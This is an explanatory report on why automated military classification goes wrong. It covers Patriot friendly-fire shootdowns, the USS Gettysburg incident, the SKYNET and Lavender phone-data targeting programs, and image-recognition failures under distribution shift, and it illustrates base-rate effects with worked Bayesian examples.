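After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had kept batteries in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that people could take a second look before anything fired. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the battle at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the order amounted to a command to fire. The interceptor flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft.

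Other accounts differ on what the track represented. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command's investigators concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Riggs (2004) also reported in *Blue On Blue*, citing unnamed army sources, that the aircraft appeared as a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery itself. The difference matters because misclassifying a real aircraft suggests a fault in the classification rule, while tracking a nonexistent missile suggests a fault in the sensors. The question is hard to settle because the unit's data recorders were not working.

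Under either explanation, the batteries' agreement was weak confirmation, because the same interference or aircraft could have misled several radars that shared software. The Belgrade reviewers' agreement was also weak confirmation.

There were warnings before the invasion. Riggs, who was with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, repeatedly saw false missile tracks. Once, a contractor burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot, and they later said they had nearly fired on a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had met the same problem in the preceding months, but an internal army report found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

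Other crews with the same equipment avoided the error. By Riggs's account, officers at a battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other jet in White's flight change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" on their display. They had orders to launch, but their greater distance from the apparent threat gave them time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. The next day, hours after White's flight was hit, officers at the battery that had fired on him saw 15 missiles on their screen at once. They had lost contact with battalion headquarters and had authority to shoot, but they no longer trusted the display. Sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft.

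### The same rule in different skies

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators who had learned to trust the software. Such a system would suit a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days over Iraq there were nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and about 41,000 coalition sorties. The panel rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports six more Iraqi missiles that crews did not try to intercept because of where they were heading. With those included, there were still about 2,700 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

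A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected approaching would have been a warhead, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, among aircraft. Its classes kept the assumption that approaching objects were almost all missiles, which made them a flawed world model in 2003 even when the radar measured every speed and height correctly.

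Suppose a rule raises an alarm for 95 percent of enemy missiles and a false alarm for 0.1 percent of friendly flights. These rates are invented for illustration.

| | Heavy missile attack | Traffic over Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy missiles | 500 | 9 |
| Friendly flights | 1,000 | 41,000 |
| Correct alarms | 475 | about 9 |
| False alarms | 1 | 41 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 99.8% | about 17% |

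An alarm has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.001, or 950, in both columns. By Bayes' rule, false alarms outnumber correct ones when there are more than 950 friendly flights per missile. To make 99 percent of alarms correct in the Iraqi traffic, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one flight in 1,000 to about one in 475,000. A test against a simulated missile attack would not reveal the problem, because the rule would be right almost every time.

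Patriot's actual record was better than this. Nine of its 11 engagements were against real missiles, and it shot down two aircraft in about 41,000 flights. That rate somewhat understates the danger, because batteries launched nothing after White's death and later flights were not at the same risk. The number of flights also understates the number of chances for error. The panel estimated that, with some 60 batteries in the field, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure could be expected to kill people.

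The overall record also combines different classes of target. If nine engagements were against ballistic missiles and one was against the F/A-18, the Tornado was the only object that a Patriot crew engaged as an anti-radiation missile. When no real members of a class are in the air, every alarm for that class is false, however accurate the classification rule is.

None of this proves that crews should ignore doubtful alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an alarm is correct, *M* the expected deaths if a real missile gets through, and *F* the deaths from shooting down a friendly aircraft. If the only choices are to fire now or never, firing saves lives on average when

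*p* > *F* / (*M* + *F*)

With *F* at 2 and *M* at 20, the threshold is about 9 percent, so even the 17 percent in the example would justify a launch. A missile with a chemical warhead, which commanders feared in 2003, could lower the threshold further. This is the best defence of a rule that allows launches at a low *p*. But crews could often check the flight data or wait some seconds for the track to develop. A low *p* makes that check much more valuable, because most checks will reveal a friendly aircraft. When there is no time to check, the better remedy is to keep friendly aircraft out of the battery's path.

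### Whether Patriot performed as designed

There is a good case that Patriot worked as designed when it shot down the Tornado. The track met the programmed criteria, the aircraft did not answer the query, and the crew followed its rules. Central Command found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Patriot also did its main job of stopping missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and no missile that Patriot engaged did any damage.

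If this case is right, responsibility moves from the crew to the people who chose the criteria, the training and the level of automation. When the army was developing Patriot, Hawley was among those who advised against using automatic mode against aircraft, and the first guidance to units ruled it out. The army came to favour automatic mode after using it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning about the human side of automated air defence, and a specialist on the army's later investigation told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

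The defence that the system worked as designed is weaker for the F/A-18. If Hawley is right about the interference, the radar reported an object that wasn't there, which it wasn't designed to do. The officer's order to make the launchers ready had the effect the software specified, but not the one he intended. An army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley considered this unfair, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had encouraged. The army had partly taught them automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output with too little checking.

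### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. There were no further shoot-downs, but there were no more missile attacks either, so the war did not show how much the restriction would have weakened missile defence. Hawley thought that approval from higher command would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

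Exercises had already shown that Mode 4 performed poorly, and the Defense Science Board called for it to be repaired. The Board also called for safe return corridors for aircraft and more operator control. It found that Patriot, airborne radar planes and naval air defences did not share a common picture, partly because they lacked the communication links and could not match one another's tracks. In Britain, the commander who reviewed the RAF inquiry recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. Such a warning would have let the Tornado's crew use the lost-IFF procedure.

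The army added more oversight of engagement decisions and began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley welcomed this but noted that training was not much longer than before. He also noted that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. After a later software upgrade, the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found that training was still inadequate for complex engagements, as it had been in three earlier tests.

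### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The US Navy's investigation of a more recent case shows that many of these faults can recur on a different system. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile of the kind Yemen's Houthi forces had been launching. The jet's two crew members ejected before the ship's missile hit, and rescuers recovered them. A second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet.

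As in 2003, the aircraft were returning to base. A jet on its way to land descends towards the forces defending its base, roughly as an attacking missile does. The Houthis had just fired drones and cruise missiles at the ships, so it was reasonable to expect a missile, but it was also reasonable to expect returning aircraft because the carrier had launched strikes hours earlier. The cruiser had not helped plan those strikes and had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

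The ship's IFF equipment had failed intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. They could easily have attributed a missing reply to the jet rather than to a fault in their own equipment. The data link that shared aircraft positions was also unreliable. The Navy found that the IFF problem affected other ships too, and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the ships' combat system.

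Investigators still put much of the blame on people. The captain's decision was "wrong when measured against the totality of information" available to him, and his team failed to help him regain an accurate picture. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors willing to challenge a mistake. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) recounts a voice call of "Stop shooting at us" that could have corrected the picture. Word of possible friendly fire then spread for minutes without anyone giving an order.

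Two cases from 2026 have no published investigation yet. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March. TWZ relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter had fired on them, after early rumours had blamed ground-based defences. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December, during Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot survived.

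## Inferring who is a combatant from behaviour and phone data

A Patriot crew could at least measure an object's speed and height, but fighters without uniforms look like their neighbours. Intelligence agencies therefore search for indirect signs in people's calls, journeys and contacts, and phone data lets them search a whole population at once. The US National Security Agency (NSA) tested a program called SKYNET on about 55 million phones in Pakistan, and the Israeli military has used one called Lavender in Gaza.

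### From known members to a list of names

Analysts first collect example phones that they believe belong to members of the group, and a much larger set, often drawn at random, that they assume belong to other people. Software then turns each phone's records into features, numbers that describe its owner's behaviour, such as how many phone masts the phone connects to in a week, how many nights it spends away from home, what share of its calls are incoming, and which other phones it contacts.

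A learning algorithm searches for combinations of features that separate the examples from everyone else. SKYNET used a random forest, which consists of many decision trees. The algorithm builds each tree from a random part of the data, as a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether the phone connected to more than 40 masts in a week. A phone's score is the average of the outputs of all the trees.

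The program scores everyone, including millions of people no analyst has looked at. Someone then sets a threshold, and the owners of phones that score above it go on a list. The score measures only resemblance, so a score of 80 out of 100 does not mean an 80 percent chance of membership unless someone has calibrated the scores.

### How a good detector produces a bad list

Suppose that 1,000 combatants live among a million people, and that a program flags 90 percent of the combatants and 1 percent of everyone else. It flags 900 combatants and 9,990 others, so only about 8 percent of the 10,890 people on its list are combatants. A flag is strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 90, but the prior odds that a person was a combatant were only 1 to 999.

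As with Patriot, an unrepresentative test would hide the problem. If the test included equal numbers of combatants and civilians, 99 percent of the people the program flagged would be combatants.

Moving the threshold changes the list in a way that its average accuracy does not show. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented rates for a stricter and a looser threshold.

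| Threshold | Combatants flagged | Others flagged | Combatants as share of the list | Combatants as share of the names added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 500 | 50% | – |
| Medium | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 4% |
| Low | 980 | 49,950 | 2% | 0.2% |

The clearest cases have the highest scores, so lowering the threshold adds people who are less likely to be combatants than those already on the list. Lowering it from medium to low adds 40,040 people, of whom 80 are combatants. A commander who runs out of targets and asks for more names will get these people. An accuracy figure measured on the earlier, shorter list doesn't apply to them. The threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does, which a shortage of targets doesn't change.

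Analysts can raise the base rate by applying the program to a smaller group. If the 1,000 combatants were among 5,000 people, the program would flag 900 combatants and 40 other people. But if analysts choose the group by looking for people who have phoned known fighters, they count that evidence twice when the program also raises scores because of those calls.

### Examples and features

Agencies usually know only a few members of a secret organisation, the ones who were easiest to find. A program trained on them will look for other people who make the mistakes that exposed them. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that SKYNET's model would overlook terrorists who differ statistically from those in its training data (*The NSA’s SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, 2016). Such a program can therefore miss the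 more careful fighters even while it flags thousands of civilians.

Another problem is that civilians share the features. The Intercept (2015) published some of the behaviour that SKYNET's analysts looked for, including swapping SIM cards or handsets excessively, receiving calls without making any, visiting airports, taking overnight trips, and travelling from Peshawar to Lahore or Faisalabad and back within a month. A courier might do all of this, but so might a trader, a lorry driver or a reporter. People who can't afford phone credit also often rely on others to call them.

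Several such signs together look more convincing than they should. Suppose overnight trips, airport visits and regular journeys between two cities are each five times as common among couriers as among other people. If the signs were independent, the likelihood ratio for someone who showed all three would be 5 × 5 × 5, or 125. But a sales representative who shows one of them probably shows the others too, for the same innocent reason, so the true ratio may not be much above 5. A random forest can learn from data that the signs go together if it has enough examples, but an analyst who reads them as separate items in a file may treat them as independent evidence.

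Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* points out that belonging to a suspect network does not by itself make someone a lawful target. Whether a civilian has lost protection by taking a direct part in hostilities depends largely on that person's actions, but metadata (records of who called whom, when and where) mostly reveals associations and habits. An agency that relies on metadata may gradually start judging people by whom they know instead of what they have done.

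### The Takhar strike, 2010

Scoring or tracking a phone does not establish who is carrying it. In September 2010, US forces in Afghanistan attacked a convoy in Takhar province and announced that they had killed Muhammad Amin, the Taliban's deputy shadow governor there. In *The Takhar Attack* (2011), Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research organisation, concluded that the man they had killed was Zabet Amanullah, who had not fought for the Taliban since 2001 and was campaigning for his nephew in a parliamentary election. Several of his companions also died. Amin was alive in Pakistan, where the researcher Michael Semple interviewed him.

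According to Clark, intelligence analysts had been following Amin's calls. They came to believe that he had started using a phone he had previously been calling, and that he now went by the name Zabet Amanullah. From then on, they attributed Amanullah's activity on his own phone to Amin. When Clark asked the special forces about the real Amanullah, they told her they had been tracking the phones, not a name, and insisted the technical evidence was irrefutable.

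The technical evidence may well have been excellent on the point it could address, which was where the phone was. The chance of hitting the intended person depends on two things, and both have to be right:

P(right person) = P(the file describes a real fighter) × P(the holder of the phone is that fighter)

If analysts are 95 percent sure of a phone's location and 80 percent sure that its user is the target, they can be only 76 percent sure that they have located the target. Weeks of further tracking can make the phone's location more certain without making the user's identity any more certain. For that, someone has to check who the user is by means other than tracking the phone. This would have been easy in Takhar, because Amanullah was well known and had telephoned the district police chief about security on the morning of the strike.

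### SKYNET

The most detailed public evidence about scoring a whole population comes from NSA slides of June 2012, leaked by Edward Snowden and published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015). The analysts wanted to find couriers for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. Using 80 features of each phone, they compared seven known courier phones with 100,000 phones drawn at random from Pakistan, all of which they assumed belonged to innocent people.

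To test the program, the analysts left out each courier phone in turn, trained the program on the other six, and checked whether it could identify the one left out. At a threshold that missed half the couriers, the random forest wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of the random phones. The analysts then added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", and the false-alarm rate fell to 0.008 percent.

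Among 55 million phones, a false-positive rate of 0.18 percent means 99,000 wrongly flagged phones, and a rate of 0.008 percent means 4,400. (Grothoff and Porup give about 15,000 for the lower rate because they apply it to Pakistan's whole population, most of whose phones the program did not score.) Nobody outside the agencies knows how many al-Qaeda couriers there were in Pakistan. If there were 100, the version with the lower rate would have found 50 of them and wrongly flagged 4,400 other phones, so about 1 percent of its flags would have been correct. Half its flags would have been correct only if there were 8,800 couriers.

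George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, made the main counterargument to Grothoff and Porup. He argued that if the NSA applied the program only to people within two steps of a known suspect, the base rate would be much higher and the program would flag far fewer innocent people. This is right in principle, but in the experiment on the slides, the analysts scored every phone they had seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, and they noted that they had not started from known suspects' contacts.

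#### How far to trust the error rates

Ball said the evaluation would be "completely bullshit" if the NSA had tested the model on the same records it trained on. It hadn't done so for the couriers, whom it held out one at a time, a standard method when examples are scarce. The slides don't show whether the 100,000 random phones in the test were also in the training data. If they were, the model had already learned to give those phones low scores, and the false-alarm rate for phones it hadn't trained on would be higher than 0.18 percent.

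Grothoff and Porup add that a small random sample leaves out most of an ordinary person's contacts, so the seven couriers, who came from one connected cluster, stand out artificially. This objection is weaker if the NSA computed each phone's features from its complete records before drawing the sample, which would be the natural way to do it.

A more serious weakness is that the test included only seven couriers. Finding four of seven is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a true detection rate anywhere from 18 to 90 percent. The false-alarm rate is also unreliable, because the analysts measured it at the threshold that missed half the couriers, and with only seven phones, a single courier's score can determine that threshold. The improvement from 0.18 to 0.008 percent meant flagging 8 random phones instead of 180. On another measure, based on how high the held-out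 couriers ranked, the extra training data made the results slightly worse.

The extra examples were also less reliable than the first seven. A phone that appears in a report about couriers may belong to a courier's relative. The analysts kept the phones whose travel patterns they found "interesting", then trained a program to recognise travel patterns, so the training data partly reflected their own assumptions about how couriers travel.

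A second test used phones that the NSA already had under surveillance. The 500 highest-scoring phones in the full scan included 21 of these, against an expected 0.64 in a random 500. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track. The result does show that the scores were far from random, but a phone under surveillance doesn't necessarily belong to a courier. According to The Intercept, the part of the list visible on the slide included members of Pakistan's intelligence service and someone described only as a "Sikh Extremist". If analysts had chosen some of these phones for surveillance because their owners' travel looked suspicious, the program was partly reproducing their earlier judgment.

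#### The journalist with the high score

Of the phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, the analysts thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Zaidan had interviewed Osama bin Laden and received his taped messages. The slide about him shows his photograph, a watch-list number and the label "member of Al-Qa'ida". He absolutely denied being a member, and letters from bin Laden's compound treat him as a journalist. In one, bin Laden discussed Zaidan's plans for a documentary and did not want him to interview the family.

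The score was reasonable for the program's task, although critics have presented the case as an absurd failure of the algorithm. The program looked for people who moved like al-Qaeda's couriers, and a reporter who travels to meet al-Qaeda's leaders does move like one. An agency hunting for bin Laden had an obvious interest in such a person, whatever one thinks of spying on journalists.

The mistake was to infer that Zaidan was a "member" because he "moves like a courier", and the program was not responsible for that inference. The label probably came from an older file, since he already had a number in the US government's database of people with suspected terrorist connections. An analyst who saw the file and the score together could take each as support for the other, even though both may have resulted from his contact with al-Qaeda through his job.

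#### Whether SKYNET led to strikes

No published document shows that a SKYNET score alone led to anyone's death. The slides describe preliminary results. Another NSA presentation, summarised in the ACLU's *SKYNET* (2015), includes a stage of "analytic triage" after the automated analysis. Killing couriers would also have made little sense as a general policy, since the purpose of finding a courier is to follow him. The Intercept notes that the CIA found bin Laden's house by tracking a courier through his calls.

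The title of Grothoff and Porup's article suggests thousands of innocent deaths, but they concede in the text that they don't know what happened after the program labelled people. However, Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". According to Just Security, programs like SKYNET most likely supplied one input among several. If so, their effect depended on how much weight people gave the score and whether the other inputs were independent of it, neither of which is public.

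### Signature strikes

Takhar and SKYNET both involved a search for particular people. In a signature strike, forces attack unidentified people because their behaviour matches a pattern associated with fighters. Cori Crider, a human rights lawyer, wrote in The Jordan Times' *Killer algorithms* that most US drone strikes were of this kind. She described one that killed relatives of a Yemeni man named Faisal. She inferred that the crew had almost certainly acted on a software recommendation, because the US relied heavily on signals data in Yemen, where it had few human sources.

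The value of a behaviour pattern as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the pattern is among fighters than among other people in the place where the crew uses it. If 90 percent of groups of fighters carry rifles but so do 60 percent of other groups of men in the same valley, seeing rifles multiplies the odds that a group are fighters by 1.5. In a region where few civilians own guns, the same sight could multiply those odds by 50. Analysts who learn a signature in one region and apply it in another can therefore make serious errors even if they read every image correctly.

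Not knowing the names also makes errors harder to count. Just Security reports that US officials classified the vast majority of people killed in drone strikes as "unknown". Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The Pentagon rejected any such legal presumption in its *Law of War Manual* at the time, and asked commanders to decide in good faith based on the information they had. It revised the manual in 2023 to require them to presume that a person has protected status. Neither version of the manual specifies how probable it must be that someone is a fighter before they attack.

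### Lavender

In Gaza, the Israeli military apparently used scores of this kind to produce targets during a full-scale war. Abraham's (2024) *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting there after October 2023. They told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, including junior ones, and that the army treated its output "as if it were a human decision". According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Israel Used AI System ‘Lavender’ to Identify Palestinian Potential Targets*, only four of the six gave the 37,000 figure, and they were referring to one stage early in the war.

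By these accounts, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. It learned from data on known operatives and looked for signs such as membership of a messaging group with a known militant, or frequent changes of phone and address. As Fortune (2024) also noted, people who had worked with the system said its training data included civil defence workers. A program trained to treat these workers as militants will wrongly flag others who do the same job.

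The war also made these signs less reliable. When bombing drives hundreds of thousands of people from their homes, changing address is no longer unusual. One officer told Abraham that Palestinians changed phones all the time during the war, lost them, or gave them to a friend or a wife, and that no automatic method could reliably determine whose number was whose. The same error occurred in Takhar, but this system handled tens of thousands of people.

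#### The threshold and the 10 percent

One of Abraham's sources said the number of names on Lavender's list kept changing because it depended on how broadly officers defined "Hamas operative". When they defined the term broadly, the system began to list police officers and civil defence staff.

The officers had reason to want a long list. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, recounts an Israeli newspaper's report of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war. The chief of staff said that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and was told that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the army said it had attacked 15,000. That figure gives an idea of the demand for targets, but it does not measure Lavender's contribution, because many of the targets were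 buildings that Lavender had nothing to do with.

The sources put the error rate at about 10 percent, based on a manual check of a sample. This must be the share of people on the list who were wrongly included, because wrongly flagging 10 percent of Gaza's 2.3 million people would have produced a list of well over 200,000. On a list of 37,000, a 10 percent error rate is about 3,700 people with little or no connection to a militant group.

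If the other 33,300 were militants, Lavender wrongly marked about 0.16 percent of everyone else in Gaza. SKYNET's first version had almost the same false-alarm rate, 0.18 percent, yet nearly all its flags would have been wrong for any plausible number of couriers. Lavender's list could be 90 percent correct because militants were a far larger share of Gaza's population than couriers were of Pakistan's. The base-rate objection is therefore much weaker against Lavender than against SKYNET.

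Other doubts about the 10 percent error rate are stronger. The rate depends on what the checkers counted as correct. If they used the same broad definition of an operative as the training data, a civil defence worker could have been counted as a correct identification. The rate also applies only to the threshold at which they drew the sample, and the names that officers added by lowering that threshold would have been wrong more often. If many people changed phones after the check, the error rate would have risen without any change to the program.

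#### The dispute over review

One officer who approved names told Abraham that he usually spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to confirm that it was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". The army did not require officers to look at the raw intelligence. The program had learned from data on militants, almost all of whom are men, so confirming a target's sex would have caught few of its mistakes. Officers tracked many of the marked men to their family homes and bombed them there at night, so a mistaken strike often killed a household.

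The Israeli military denied this account from the start. In its 2024 response to the Guardian, it said it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

A later Washington Post investigation (December 2024, republished by the NZ Herald) contradicts part of that denial. It describes Lavender as a machine-learning tool that predicts, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Some intelligence officers had long worried that the technology concealed flaws. Reports to senior leaders omitted how the military had derived its intelligence, so a commander could not tell whether it came from an analyst or from a program's prediction.

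Kahn and colleagues cite the same investigation to support a conclusion more favourable to the military. In a footnote, they judge that the early reports of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept under Israel's rules of engagement. They consider the matter outside their paper's scope and give no figures for review times.

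The two positions are closer than they look. If commanders decided that 90 percent was good enough, there was little for a reviewer to do, and 20 seconds would be the expected result of the policy. On that reading, the officers were not succumbing to automation bias, since they accepted the program's output exactly as readily as their superiors intended. The responsibility then lies with whoever accepted one error in ten. One officer's habit, on the other hand, is thin evidence for how the whole army worked over many months, and the time that others spent may have varied a good deal. (Experiments on how people review machine recommendations give some idea of what a longer look would have achieved.)

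In a 2025 Associated Press report, an intelligence officer said the only incriminating evidence against some people was a spreadsheet with the Arabic title "finals", which turned out to be a list of school pupils taking exams. He caught the mistake by opening the file, a kind of check that Abraham's sources said the army did not require. Another 2025 report, in the New York Times, described an AI audio tool that helped find the approximate location of a Hamas commander, Ibrahim Biari, from his phone calls. The identification was correct, but the air strike that killed him also killed a large number of civilians.

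#### The argument in 2026

The dispute revived in September 2026, when Abraham and Rachel Szor released *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew military abbreviation for collateral damage. In +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’*, they say they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. The IDF (Israel Defense Forces) rejected the allegations "categorically" and objected that nobody could verify the anonymous witnesses' identities or roles. In a longer rebuttal, the military denied that it had let AI select targets, Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

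i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) reports a more specific defence from a military official, who says that targeting has seven stages and that the film's witnesses served only in the first, with no access to the rest. If so, a name that passed a quick check still had to pass six more stages. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* supports this by quoting Abraham's own 2024 article, in which a source said that bombing remained "subject to an examination of collateral damage".

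How much the later stages could have helped depends on what they examined. An estimate of collateral damage counts the people around the target and assumes the target's identity is correct. If the man is not a militant, killing him has no military advantage and no number of civilian deaths is proportionate, but the calculation will give the same result as it would for a real militant. A stage in which someone rechecked the underlying intelligence would be a real safeguard. The military has not published enough about the seven stages to show whether there was one, or how many names it removed.

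Some critics regard the whole approach as unlawful. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that found Lavender in violation of international humanitarian law. Ben Daniel argues that even accurate scoring does harm, because it supplies enough individually approved targets to allow killing on a scale that the older procedures could not have sustained. Better data would not answer his objection, because attacking junior militants at home with their families would have killed thousands of other people even if the target list had been perfect.

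## Image recognition when conditions differ from training

SKYNET and Lavender had to infer whether someone belonged to a group, which no sensor can record. Recognising a tank from the air should be easier, because a tank has a shape. Software often does it almost perfectly in tests, but the test images usually come from the same places, seasons and sensors as the training images. When those conditions change, accuracy can fall from above 90 percent to below 30.

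### What can change between training and use

Developers train an image-recognition network on images that people have labelled. Let *x* be an image and *y* its true class. The training images are a sample from a distribution P(*x*, *y*), which describes how often each combination of image and class occurs. Distribution shift means that the images the network classifies in use come from a different distribution, Q(*x*, *y*).

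Sometimes only the inputs change, and a given image still means what it meant before:

Q(*x*) ≠ P(*x*), while Q(*y*|*x*) = P(*y*|*x*)

A network trained on images of tanks on sand may have trouble recognizing tanks in snow because it had no such images to learn from. Adding snowy images to its training should help.

The class frequencies can also change, while each class looks the same as before:

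Q(*y*) ≠ P(*y*), while Q(*x*|*y*) = P(*x*|*y*)

Suppose developers train a network on equal numbers of missile launchers and lorries. It gives one image a well-calibrated 90 percent probability of showing a launcher, or odds of 9 to 1. In a district where one such vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the prior odds are 1 to 99 instead of 1 to 1. The correct odds for the image are therefore 9 × 1/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8 percent. This correction requires no retraining, but someone has to know the new base rate.

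Finally, the same appearance can come to mean something else:

Q(*y*|*x*) ≠ P(*y*|*x*)

Suppose every launcher-shaped object in the training images was a launcher, and the enemy then puts out one inflatable decoy for each real launcher. If the decoys look the same as real launchers in images, the probability that such an image shows a real launcher falls from nearly 1 to 0.5, and a closer look at the image won't help. A similar problem arises when a barracks becomes a clinic without any visible change, and in that case the site's record is also outdated.

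### Reports from the field, 2017 to 2026

Project Maven first deployed its algorithms in Somalia at the end of 2017 to find objects in drone footage. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that special operations troops found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it. During one raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed. Even so, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong. A detector with a low threshold can easily find objects that people miss and still be wrong most of the time.

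*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a 2021 account by Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, of a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. At first, the program's data came from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25 percent of the time, but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". Simpson blamed the training data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result doesn't show which change caused the errors.

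Maven had similar trouble when it moved between regions. Manson told The Wire China that algorithms that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30 percent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green and the objects were different. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, or tell an intact tank from one that had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had its contractors retrain the algorithms, and the scores began to recover. By May, according to Kraus, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Maven's "points of interest" to the Ukrainians.

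The best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts comes from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times' summary, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent, but Maven's rate fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) also gives a figure below 30 percent, for deserts where the weather can quickly change the landscape, and says snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder Maven.

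These percentages are hard to interpret because "accuracy" can mean several things. If the 60 percent is the share of real targets that Maven found, for instance, it does not show how many civilian objects the software wrongly flagged. The comparison with analysts is also uncertain. Manson said the Maven team had struggled to test its algorithms partly because it had no human baseline. Team members also thought the comparison was unfair, Manson said, because software can search areas far too large for people to watch.

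More recent evidence is mixed. In 2023, the US began a large effort to collect images of Chinese vessels, and officials have since shown the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that recognises a Chinese destroyer. But Manson reports that accuracy at sea is "not where anyone would want it to be". On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt the tracking. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged.

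The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image recognition in 2023, is more positive. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes the software as separating objects from non-objects "with high accuracy". The agency has also started to accredit image models against common criteria for accuracy, reliability and security. MeriTalk reported that two had passed, one of them from Maven. Accreditation will be most informative if it includes tests in places and weather that the developers did not choose. Learning from actual strikes is harder. When Airwars asked about a strike in Iraq in 2024 that killed a student, a US spokesperson replied that the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used Maven. Without records of which strikes used the software, a military can't compare the software's errors in snow with those on sand.

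### Radar images

Public benchmarks let researchers study the effect of changing one condition at a time. Many of them use synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from echoes collected along an aircraft's path and works at night and through cloud. The standard test for over 25 years has been MSTAR, a US military set of images of ten military vehicles. Researchers usually train a network on images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal and test it on images taken at 15 degrees. Recent networks score about 99 percent.

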